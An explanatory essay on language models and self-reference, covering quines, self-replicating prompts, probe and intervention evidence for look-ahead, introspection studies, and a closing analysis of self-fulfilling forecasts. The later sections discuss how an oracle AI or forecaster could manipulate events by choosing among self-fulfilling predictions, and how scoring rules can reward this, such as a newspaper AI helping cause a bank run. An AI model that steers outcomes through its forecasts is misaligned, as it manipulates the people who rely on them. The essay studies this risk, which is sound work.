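The best-known report of a language model writing a quine dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In the LessWrong post *GPT can write Quines now (GPT-4)*, Critch (2023) describes asking for a Python script that normally prints "Hello world" but prints its own source code when run with the option `-s`, without reading or writing files. GPT-4 produced a working script on its first attempt. Critch reported that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had failed to do so.

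Commenters disputed how much of the answer was new. One noted that Rosetta Code, a site that collects solutions to programming problems, describes the same trick GPT-4 had used. Others searched for a quine with a "Hello world" option and found none. Several concluded that GPT-4 had adapted a known pattern but disagreed about how impressive that was. One argued that a program that holds its code as a string is little different from any other program that prints a string.

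A commenter's results weakened the contrast with GPT-3.5. Given the same task, GPT-3.5 first wrote a script that opened its own file. After the commenter pointed out the mistake, it wrote versions that used GPT-4's method. Regenerating the answer also produced scripts that called Python's `inspect.getsource`. The commenter considered these more sophisticated, but they still broke the rule because that function normally reads the source file.

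GPT-4's script is probably a known quine pattern with a new addition. GPT-4 had to put the "Hello world" code in both the program and the template, and a copied answer would not have included that code. This is evidence that GPT-4 adapted the pattern, though it comes from a single success. Even a completely original quine would not have been evidence of look-ahead.

No systematic test of quine writing seems to have followed. Current models handle far harder programming tasks, so a plain Python quine probably wouldn't reveal differences between them.

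### Variants that limit recall

The simplest variant adds a payload, some extra text or behaviour that the quine must also reproduce. A random payload rules out a memorised answer but leaves the recipe intact. It can also test whether a model understands the template. If the payload is the comment `#100%`, the correct program is

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)#100%%';print(s%s)#100%
```

with the percent sign doubled inside the template. A model that copies the comment unchanged into the template produces a program that crashes.

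A commenter on Critch's post suggested banning certain functions, and a tester could ban characters in the same way. Banning the percent sign excludes the short quine above but not the Rosetta Code version, which marks the gap with braces. Banning braces as well still leaves this one:

```
s='print("s="+repr(s)+";"+s)';print("s="+repr(s)+";"+s)
```

It has no gap and prints the string twice, once with quotation marks and once without. Each ban pushes a model towards less common constructions, but Kleene's theorem applies to whole languages, not to what remains after a ban. If the tester allowed only digits, for instance, a Python program could not print anything, so the only quine would be the empty program.

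An unfamiliar programming language makes recall even less likely. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models in such languages, although on ordinary tasks rather than quines. It used 80 problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck, for example, has eight commands that operate on a tape of memory cells, and Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. A solution had to pass all six tests for its problem.

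The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript but at most 11% in any of the unusual languages, even with documentation in the prompt. Three solved examples raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 often wrote valid code that did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they could run.

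Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested models on the same problems in four of the languages, but gave them a workspace where they could edit files and run code any number of times. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems. The table compares its score with the workspace to its best score from the earlier study's five prompting methods, some of which included up to five rounds of feedback.

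| Language | Public GitHub repositories | GPT-5.4, best prompting method | GPT-5.4, with workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Python has 684,596 repositories by the same measure. Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores largely to scarce training data. That explanation fits the gap between Python and the other languages, but not the order within the table. GPT-5.4 did best in Befunge-98 and failed completely in Whitespace, even though Whitespace has more repositories. Some of the difficulty must come from the languages themselves or from having to write programs without running them.

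The workspace results also show how a model could avoid most of the work of writing an unusual quine. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote Python programs that generated the code. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of the 80 Brainfuck problems this way, compared with 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4 solved 79 with generated code and 29 without it. This approach suits quines because a short Python script can turn the program's working half into its stored half without a copying error.

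Knowing a strategy isn't always enough to carry it out. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the generator strategy, and it solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same number as without the description. With a library of working helper code, it solved 64. A model could likewise explain the two halves of a quine correctly and still fail to build one in Brainfuck.

A tester who uses an unfamiliar language should therefore withhold tools and include a control task, such as writing a program of similar length that prints some other fixed text. If a model fails both tasks, the language is the likely obstacle. A model may still recall a quine in an unusual language if the language is well known, since programmers enjoy writing quines in such languages. A small invented language with its own interpreter would reduce this risk.

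### Prompts that return themselves

Some people also use "quine" for a prompt that a language model returns unchanged, so that M(x) = x, where M(x) is the model's reply to x. The model takes the place of the interpreter, but unlike an interpreter it may reply differently each time. *SOCK* (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025) tests for an unrelated kind of self-replication, in which a model sets up a running copy of itself.

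The prompt "Repeat this message exactly" is a trivial solution because the model only has to copy. A quine needs a stored template because a program usually has no access to its own text, but a model can always read its whole prompt. An instruction to repeat the prompt is equivalent to the `Q` command in HQ9+ or to a program that reads its own file, and it works with almost any additional text.

Models can make small errors even when copying text. One prompt in the discussion of Critch's post, generated by GPT-4, was "Kindly replicate this exact text: Kindly replicate this exact text." A commenter tried it 30 times on GPT-3.5, which reproduced it perfectly 29 times and left out the final full stop once. The commenter found that the prompt no longer reproduced itself without the full stop. Errors can also build up over generations. TJF.lol's *Building an Evolving Python Quine with ChatGPT*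 (2024) describes a script that prompts ChatGPT to recreate the script and then runs the reply, and the copies gradually mutate.

*Quines in LLM* (2024), a blog post, rejects "echo" prompts as cheating and builds a prompt on the two-part plan. The prompt contains a paragraph named P and tells the model to return the first two lines of P, then P itself in a code block, then its last three lines. Together these make up the whole prompt. The blogger found it hard to make models follow the instructions without adding anything. This is a reasonable test of following instructions, but the entire answer is still visible in the prompt.

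Prompts can also reproduce themselves without any instruction to copy. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) gave a model a starting text and repeatedly used its latest reply as the next prompt. This is repeated substitution again, with a language model in place of a letter count. They ran three small open models with 15 random seeds each. They counted a prompt as self-replicating once it had appeared at least four times at regular intervals, even if other texts came in between.

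| Model | Parameters | Typical number of steps until prompts repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5 billion | 13 |
| TinyDolphin | 1.1 billion | 21 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 191 |

In the published examples, which Stenzel and colleagues selected by hand, the two smaller models drifted towards polite offers of help. One of TinyDolphin's replies ended "If you need anything else, please let me know. I'm here to help!" Mistral kept the meaning of its messages but replaced some words, such as "essential" with "vital". The random seed changed at every step, so an exact repetition meant the model had given the same reply under different random choices.

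In another set-up, several models took turns rewriting a small pool of prompts. With Qwen and TinyDolphin, successive texts became nearly identical, usually differing by about two characters. TinyDolphin put a space at the start of each message, while Qwen removed the space at the end and added a line break. Stenzel and colleagues reasonably describe this as a strong tendency towards a fixed point, but a verifier requiring an exact copy would reject nearly all of these replies. A run with all three models began with passages from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and ended, more than 900 messages later, in a discussion of faulty web page code.

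The fixed points emerged through repeated exchange, in which each model only replied to the latest message. None of the models chose a prompt because it would return unchanged. In a harder task, a model would have one attempt to write a message on a given topic that a fresh copy of the same model would repeat exactly. If the message could not include instructions to copy it, the model would need some information about how it responds to text. The tester would first have to feed replies back as prompts, as Stenzel and colleagues did, to find out whether such a message exists.

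## Evidence that models represent text they have not yet written

A model can often reach the same answer without looking ahead, by drafting, by writing to fit a number or from memory, so a pass rate can't show look-ahead. Researchers have therefore looked for information about later text in models' internal activity. They have found rough signals of an answer's length before the model writes the first word and, in some models, a rhyme chosen before the model writes the line leading to it. These experiments used ordinary questions, stories and poems, so applying their results to self-referential tasks requires some argument.

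### Probes and interventions

A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer of a network computes for one token. A probe is a small classifier or predictor that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the language model unchanged. The simplest kind estimates a property, such as the length of the coming answer, as

ŷ = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the estimates are accurate for new texts, the hidden states contain information about the property.

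A model may not use the information that lets a probe predict its later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later tokens, but the task needs no planning.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Experimenters change a hidden state, for instance by adding a multiple of w or swapping in the state from another prompt, and see whether the output changes as expected. They also need a control, because a random change of the same size might have a similar effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies this standard to rhymes, counting a place in the text as a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its hidden state redirects the model to a different rhyme.

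### Length signals before the first word

In one of the broadest probing studies, Dong and colleagues gave ordinary instructions to eight open models and saved the hidden states from the end of each prompt, before the models answered. They trained probes to predict the length of each answer from these states. For models trained to follow instructions, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths, even when the probe was trained on a different collection of instructions. The correlation was weaker for base models. Other probes predicted, better than chance, which animal would appear in a story or which option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning.

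Dong and colleagues call this planning, but they leave open whether the models use the information. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. On Llama 3 8B, which both papers studied, their probe worked about as well as the original. They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from the other. If these states had determined the animal, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and in more than 70% the animal didn't change. The models could still use the rest of the original prompt, so they may have chosen the animal only when they reached that point in the sentence.

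*How Much is Left?* gives more detailed figures on length, from linear probes on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average errors in tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline always guesses the median length for that set of prompts.

| Prompts | Baseline error | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 150 | 5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 59 | 42 |
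| Short factual questions (TriviaQA) | 58 | 44 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 166 | 115 |
| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 204 | 117 |

The probe did best on counting down, but the prompt for that task states the starting number, which determines the length of the response. Probes trained on counting tasks never beat the baseline in 22 tests on ordinary questions, so they had probably learned to detect the number in the prompt.

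The prompt also explains some of the probe's accuracy on ordinary questions. On GSM8K, a simple statistical model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved half of the probe's improvement over the baseline. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) reports that multimodal reasoning models write more reasoning for questions they are less likely to get right. A hidden state that encodes a question's difficulty could therefore predict a long answer without representing any of the answer's wording.

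Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states changed the length of answers to GSM8K problems. They averaged 227 tokens without the intervention, 155 with a strong push towards shorter answers and 283 with an equally strong push towards longer ones. The experimenters didn't test a random direction for comparison, and they note that the result doesn't show that an undisturbed model uses the signal. They also made the change at every token, so it may have affected when the model stopped without altering any plan made at the start.

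Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, found that models summarising sentences also controlled length as they wrote. Certain parts of the hidden states tracked how many tokens the model had already written. Scaling the most active parts throughout the summary changed its length, but scaling them only at the first output token was ineffective. Like the tally that Hou and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B, this signal represents text already written.

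The model's first word can also affect the length of its reasoning. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that models reason longer on GSM8K after starting with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First", even when the experimenters choose the word. A signal at the end of the prompt therefore can't fully determine the length, because the length depends partly on a word the model hasn't sampled yet.

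The probe in *How Much is Left?* predicts the length of an answer from the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, with an average error of 42 tokens. When the paper sampled ten answers to each GSM8K problem, an answer typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. The exact length was still open when the model finished reading the prompt, so no hidden state at that point could contain it, and the probe's error is not far above this limit. If the errors were normally distributed, a stated length based on the probe would be exactly right less than 1% of the time. The signal could still help a model pick a number close to the length it would naturally write, leaving less padding or cutting to do.

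Training a model to report the length of its text accurately may not help it write to a target length. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained small models to count the words in their own finished answers. This barely changed how well the models followed length instructions. One model's score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and another's from 46.0 to 46.8. The counting practice helped only when the models were also rewarded for hitting target lengths. They then scored about four points higher than models trained on the rewards alone.

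### A rhyme chosen in advance

The evidence for look-ahead is stronger for rhymes, because when experimenters changed a planned word, the line leading up to it also changed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its internal activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a rhyming couplet, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

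A model could improvise a rhyming line, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes planning as the alternative, in which the model decides on "rabbit" first and chooses the other words to lead there. In Claude, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that Claude wrote word by word without much forethought.

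When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end with "habit" and changed the earlier words to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Replacing the planned words with "green", a feature from another poem, worked only at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, for example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

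This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a later word to choose earlier ones. It may not always do so, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say their method might have missed the features in the other half.

Later studies disagree about how well smaller open models do this. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation causes the model to write both the later word and a context that suits it. They altered the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line in five Qwen-3 models. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas it ordinarily rhymed about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme often changed too, but they led to the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The model apparently kept track of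 the sound and selected a matching word when it got near the end of the line.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the hidden state at a single token before the second line altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In another test, they removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, which suggests that the second lines did lead towards their endings. The topic might explain part of this result, because a first line ending in "night" is likely to be followed by words that go well with "light".

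### Preparing for later tokens

A hidden state can contain information about later text for two reasons. The model may compute something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with later ones, which Wu, Morris and Levine call "pre-caching" in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). Or it may compute information for the next token that happens to be useful later as well, which they call "breadcrumbs". For instance, if a question's difficulty affects the first word of the answer, the model may represent the difficulty to predict that word, and the same representation would also contain information about the answer's length.

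Wu and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by changing how models are trained. In ordinary training, an error at a late token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens, which encourages preparation. Their "myopic" training blocks this adjustment, so the computation at each token is trained only to predict the next one. They measured pre-caching by how much better models performed with ordinary training than with myopic training.

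They first tried an artificial task that rewards preparation. At step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, and must output

yₙ = zₙ[sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ)xₙ.

The switch is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Ordinary models learned to compute each sine when its number arrived, which is easier than computing ten at once. Even when the task called for the sum only one time in a hundred, their loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

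The difference was much smaller for ordinary language. GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use only the current token reached 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Most of the useful information in GPT-2 was therefore breadcrumbs. But pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and it may matter even more in today's far larger ones.

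The follow-up *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for nearby words. In Gemma 2, an open model from Google, features that directly served the next token contributed more to predicting tokens a few places ahead than the features most associated with pre-caching did. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar computed information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths computed more about later steps.

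When a text opens by stating its own word count, pre-caching and breadcrumbs are hard to tell apart, because the model would use a forecast of the length immediately, to choose the number. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to make such a forecast, because the model predicts each token of an existing text and never has to continue from its own wrong number. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own outputs, may increase that pressure. A model rewarded for accurate word counts could improve by forecasting its length or by writing to fit the number it gave. Writing to fit is probably easier to learn, because the number is already in the text.

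### From one planned word to a true claim

The choice between "a" and "an" is a small example of a word that depends on later text. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is correct only because "accountant" follows. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B usually chose "an" when it was needed, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, but suppressing random features had little effect. The model was therefore using a representation of a word it had not yet written.

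Hanna and Ameisen also supplied the wrong article, as a tester might force a different word count. Even the most accurate models wrote the expected noun only 30% to 40% of the time, compared with over 80% after the right article. In a similar test, the model read that some animals had left and had to say how many remained. After a wrongly supplied "is", the two largest models tended to write "1", which fitted the verb but gave the wrong number of animals. So Qwen-3 14B could look ahead when choosing a word, yet still write to fit a different word supplied to it. Similarly, a slope near 1 in the forced-number test would show that a model can commit to a number, but wouldn't rule out look-ahead in the model's original choice.

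Correctly stating a text's word count within the text itself requires much more than choosing an article or a rhyme, because a total of 48 words is a property of the whole text, while "accountant" and "rabbit" are single words for which the models already have features. Autograms are harder still because their counts depend on one another. None of these experiments shows a model working out several linked values before it writes the first.

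Current models may be capable of more than the small or older ones in these experiments. Lindsey and colleagues found that even Claude 3.5 Haiku could work out internally that Dallas is in Texas and then name Austin as the state's capital, so a lack of visible reasoning doesn't mean that a model did little computation. When a model does reason visibly, it may already have made some of its choices before it starts. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that probes could predict whether a model would call an external tool before its visible reasoning began, and that changing the signal they detected affected the decision. A word count that seems to come from a written draft might likewise have been chosen before the draft was written.

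A tester could check whether a model uses its length signal when it states its own word count. After the model has written "This text contains exactly", the tester would add the length direction to the hidden state at the last token only and see which number comes next. If a push towards longer answers raises the number, the choice probably depends on the length signal. The push might also favour large numbers in general, so the tester should try it on an unrelated sentence, such as one about the number of guests at a party.

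## Whether success shows a model that finds self-fulfilling predictions

A published forecast can change the probability of the event it describes, just as the number in "This sentence has N letters" can change the number of letters. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers take the forecast into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability of p, the true probability of a run becomes

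f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, so the accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. After a forecast of 10% the bank will probably survive, and after a forecast of 90% it will probably fail.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about self-fulfilling predictions because some have proposed building powerful AI as an "oracle" that makes predictions and doesn't pursue goals of its own. An oracle that could choose among self-fulfilling predictions would influence events, and its record would still look accurate. A model that correctly states its own word count has also found a fixed point, meaning a statement that is still true once it has been made, so its success could look like evidence that it would find self-fulfilling predictions too.

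### An imagined prediction machine

Much of the early debate concerned the "Predict-O-Matic", a machine in a story by the researcher Abram Demski that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling predictions by default, and that if its data included facts about the machine, the learning algorithm would search them for patterns like any other data, without treating them as facts about itself.

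Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who is about to call a company overvalued. The analyst realises that the announcement would make investors sell, and the company would then no longer be overvalued. So the analyst looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. A program that simply turns data into a forecast doesn't perform this extra search. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how the machine could nevertheless go wrong.

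In the comments, Lukas Finnveden replied that the answer depends on how the machine is trained. If it learns from a fixed collection of past events, its forecasts can't affect the data. But if it publishes forecasts and is then trained on how well they matched what happened, training will favour any version that finds fixed points, because its forecasts come true. Maxwell answered that this was closer to reinforcement learning than to the design in question.

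Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that reaches a self-fulfilling prediction without searching for one. In each round it predicts A or B. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B otherwise, but if it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its predictions don't affect the outcome, so it estimates how often each outcome occurs and predicts each one at that rate. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate for B rises and it predicts B more often. Eventually it predicts B almost every time.

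Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, gives other ways a machine could arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy without self-awareness. Suppose the machine has learned only that a certain forecaster is always right, and that people will act on that forecaster's next forecast. Any story about the future in which the forecast is wrong looks implausible, so the machine revises the forecast. The new forecast changes what people in the story do, so the machine revises the events too, and it may continue until the forecast and the events agree. The forecaster could be the machine itself or a different one.

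Repeated use could have the same effect. If users keep asking the same question, and the machine accounts for people's reactions to its previous answer, its answers may settle on one that stays true. Maxwell also imagines a machine that simulates a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker copy, until one of them crashes. Each copy then bases its forecast on how people would respond to the forecast from the copy below. These are all forms of repeated substitution, which can end in a cycle instead of a fixed point. Maxwell conceded in a comment that the machine with faith in a perfect forecaster might not reach a fixed point.

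### From true sentences to self-fulfilling forecasts

The inference from self-referential tasks to a forecaster of this kind has four premises:

1. The model meets self-referential constraints.
2. Meeting them requires the model to represent its own continuation.
3. The same ability would serve when the model forecasts events that its output affects.
4. The model would use the ability there.

Models meet some of these constraints, and models that can run code or reason at length can probably meet most of them. But a model can do this without representing its continuation, by committing to a number and then writing text to fit it.

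A defender of the inference could reply that commitment is a way to make a prediction come true. An AI agent that says a job will take three hours could make that true by slowing down, without any foresight. That is a fair point about agents, but a system that only makes forecasts can't then act to make them come true. Once the newspaper has published its AI's forecast of 90%, the outcome depends on the readers. The forecast is more like the number in "This sentence has N letters", where only one fixed word follows.

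Some models choose an early word to suit a planned rhyme, so they do represent some later text. A defender could cite this as evidence that models find self-fulfilling predictions. But most of the successes reported so far come from self-referential tasks that a model can solve in easier ways.

Even if a model does represent the finished text, that may not help it forecast events. "This sentence has thirty-one letters" is true whoever or whatever wrote it, because "this sentence" refers only to the sentence. People wrote true sentences of this kind long before language models existed. A model trained on their work could learn to complete such sentences correctly the same way it learns to complete sums, because the right answer usually comes next in the training data. It would not have to represent itself as the writer or consider how its output affects anything outside the text.

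Forecasting the bank run takes more knowledge than the letter-count sentence does, because spelling alone determines how the claim changes the truth in that sentence. For the bank, the function f depends on how many people read the newspaper, how much they trust it and what they do with their savings. A model might easily solve f(p) = p when a prompt supplies f but still lack a good estimate of f for real readers. It would also need some indication that its answer will reach them.

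The best reply is Maxwell's argument about perfect forecasters. A forecast is also a text, and a model doesn't have to recognise it as its own. Suppose a model writes a news story in which a source with a perfect record makes a forecast, people react and the event follows. To keep the story consistent, the model has to choose a forecast that still comes true after people react to it, much as it would choose a number that makes a self-describing sentence true. If someone published that forecast, it would affect real readers, whoever the model had attributed it to.

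The reply shows that a model doesn't need a concept of itself to produce a self-fulfilling forecast. But the model does need knowledge of readers, and the reply doesn't show that success with sentences brings it. The ability to find a value consistent with its own consequences, once the model knows them, does carry over, but for a single probability this is usually the easy part of making the forecast.

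### Questions whose answers depend on the author

Other tests are about the model itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict properties of their own responses to other prompts, such as the second character of a response or whether it would be an even number. The models had to answer without visible reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the original prompt in a separate conversation and compared its response with the prediction. The right answer can differ between models, whereas the numbers that make "This sentence has N letters" true are the same for every writer.

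Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on unfamiliar sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%. The models might have learned from these examples how they tend to behave, so the experimenters also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

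The ability did not extend far into a response. The models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and even after training, GPT-4o predicted the third word of its response no better than always guessing the most common answer would. Such a model seems unlikely to state the exact length of a paragraph correctly before writing it, unless it can then write the paragraph to fit that length.

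Later work disagrees about privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* objects that the models needed training before they showed strong signs of it, and that one model may predict itself better than another does only because the two differ in training data or in how they learn. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using claims about how a model's behaviour would change under different conditions. Each model learned to predict both itself and the other, and after this training it predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both models are small, so this doesn't rule out privileged access in larger ones.

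*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned concepts. But it doesn't regard the results as evidence that models are aware of how they process information. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed, which seems right.

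*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from what it calls second-order computation, in which a model monitors the process that produces its decisions. A model could predict its response by running through it internally, which would give it privileged access without monitoring. Look-ahead would need only this kind of access, because a model needs information about a coming paragraph to state its length but doesn't need information about how it writes paragraphs.

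A mirror test for language models comes closer to testing whether a model plans for its own later output. In the animal version, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's body and watches whether it notices the mark in a mirror and tries to remove it. In the language-model version, the model writes one word each turn, then sees it next to a word from another source, with the labels "Source 1" and "Source 2". It has up to 20 turns to say which source it is. A good strategy is to write an unmistakable word and look for it in the next turn, which means choosing the word because it will be useful in a later response. The model could also spell out "I'm the mirror" over several turns.

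Claude Opus 4.6, with visible reasoning, won nearly every game in the easier versions, mainly by recognising its preference for words such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence". It rarely used anything that looked like a deliberate marker. When the other source copied all but the last one to three of Opus's words and continued in the same style, Opus guessed no better than chance. GPT-5.4, by contrast, usually wrote odd strings such as "zxqv9", apparently as markers, and then failed to recognise them as its own, and no model spelled out a message.

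Newer models may do better, and a model could lose this game through poor strategy rather than a lack of self-knowledge. But the game requires a model to identify its own output, and writing a self-describing sentence does not, so GPT-5.4 could still lose even if it counted its words perfectly.

### Ability and inclination

A model that can find self-fulfilling forecasts might not look for them. In a self-referential task, the model is prompted to write a text that describes itself correctly, so success shows only that the model can do this on request. Similarly, a model that writes a convincing lie when a user asks for one won't necessarily lie to other users.

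Arguably, though, anyone who asks for an accurate public forecast is implicitly asking for a fixed point, because no other forecast will be accurate once people have read it. When there is only one fixed point, the model should probably report it. The danger arises when there are several, because a request for accuracy doesn't tell the newspaper's AI whether to publish 10% or 90%, and something else has to settle the choice. Models face a similar choice when they pick a word count for their own text, but nothing outside the text depends on whether they pick 48 or 73, so their choices there are weak evidence of which of two bank forecasts they would publish.

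Training could also create the inclination, as Finnveden argued. People usually train or pay forecasters with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true probability. Squared error is one such rule, and the loss used to train language models corresponds to another. But this is guaranteed only if the forecaster can't influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes from a 1956 paper by McCarthy. If the forecaster can influence the event, the forecast with the best score may be inaccurate.

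### When an inaccurate forecast scores best

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and a chance of

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

if someone publishes a forecast of p. The only fixed point is p = 0.5. The expected squared error of a forecast is

E = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can reduce this term by making the event very likely or very unlikely.

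| Published forecast | True probability afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.200 |

The accurate forecast of 50% has the worst expected score because it leaves the event as uncertain as a coin toss. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are each off by 20 percentage points, but they tie for the best expected score because they make the event easier to predict.

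The same thing happens in the bank example. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is that a run is certain. That forecast raises the true probability of a run to 94.6%, so its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90%. A newspaper that rewarded its AI for low squared error would therefore reward it for helping to cause a run.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. When an event has only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. But such a rule penalizes errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others.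 With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward an expert for manipulating events, and proposed a class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with two outcomes.

Checking a forecaster's accuracy may not reveal the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where the only fixed point is 80%, but a forecast of 0% lowers the true probability to 2.4%. The expected squared error is 0.024 for the 0% forecast and 0.16 for the 80% forecast. The forecaster therefore does best with a forecast that is almost accurate but far from the fixed point, and that forecast makes an otherwise likely event very unlikely.

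Self-describing sentences don't have this gap between truth and score. The word count of a finished text is fixed, so a claim about it has zero error exactly when it is true. A verifier therefore rewards only fixed points. A model trained on these tasks would learn to find fixed points, but a model trained to forecast events it can influence might learn to avoid them, so skill at these tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave when forecasting such events.

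Some predictors reach fixed points by ignoring their own influence on the events they forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a predictor that treats the current true probability as given, forecasts it, and repeats the process with the resulting probability. In the example with one fixed point, forecasting 0% leads to a true probability of 20%, forecasting 20% leads to 32%, forecasting 32% leads to 39.2%, and the forecasts approach 50%. In the bank example, the predictor ends up at 10% if it starts at 50%, and at 90% if it starts at 70%. The starting point alone determines which self-fulfilling forecast the newspaper publishes.

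A predictor like this, or like Kosoy's, does not need to be able to write a sentence that counts its own letters. A model could therefore fail every self-referential task and still settle on self-fulfilling forecasts if its developers kept retraining it on events that its earlier forecasts had influenced.

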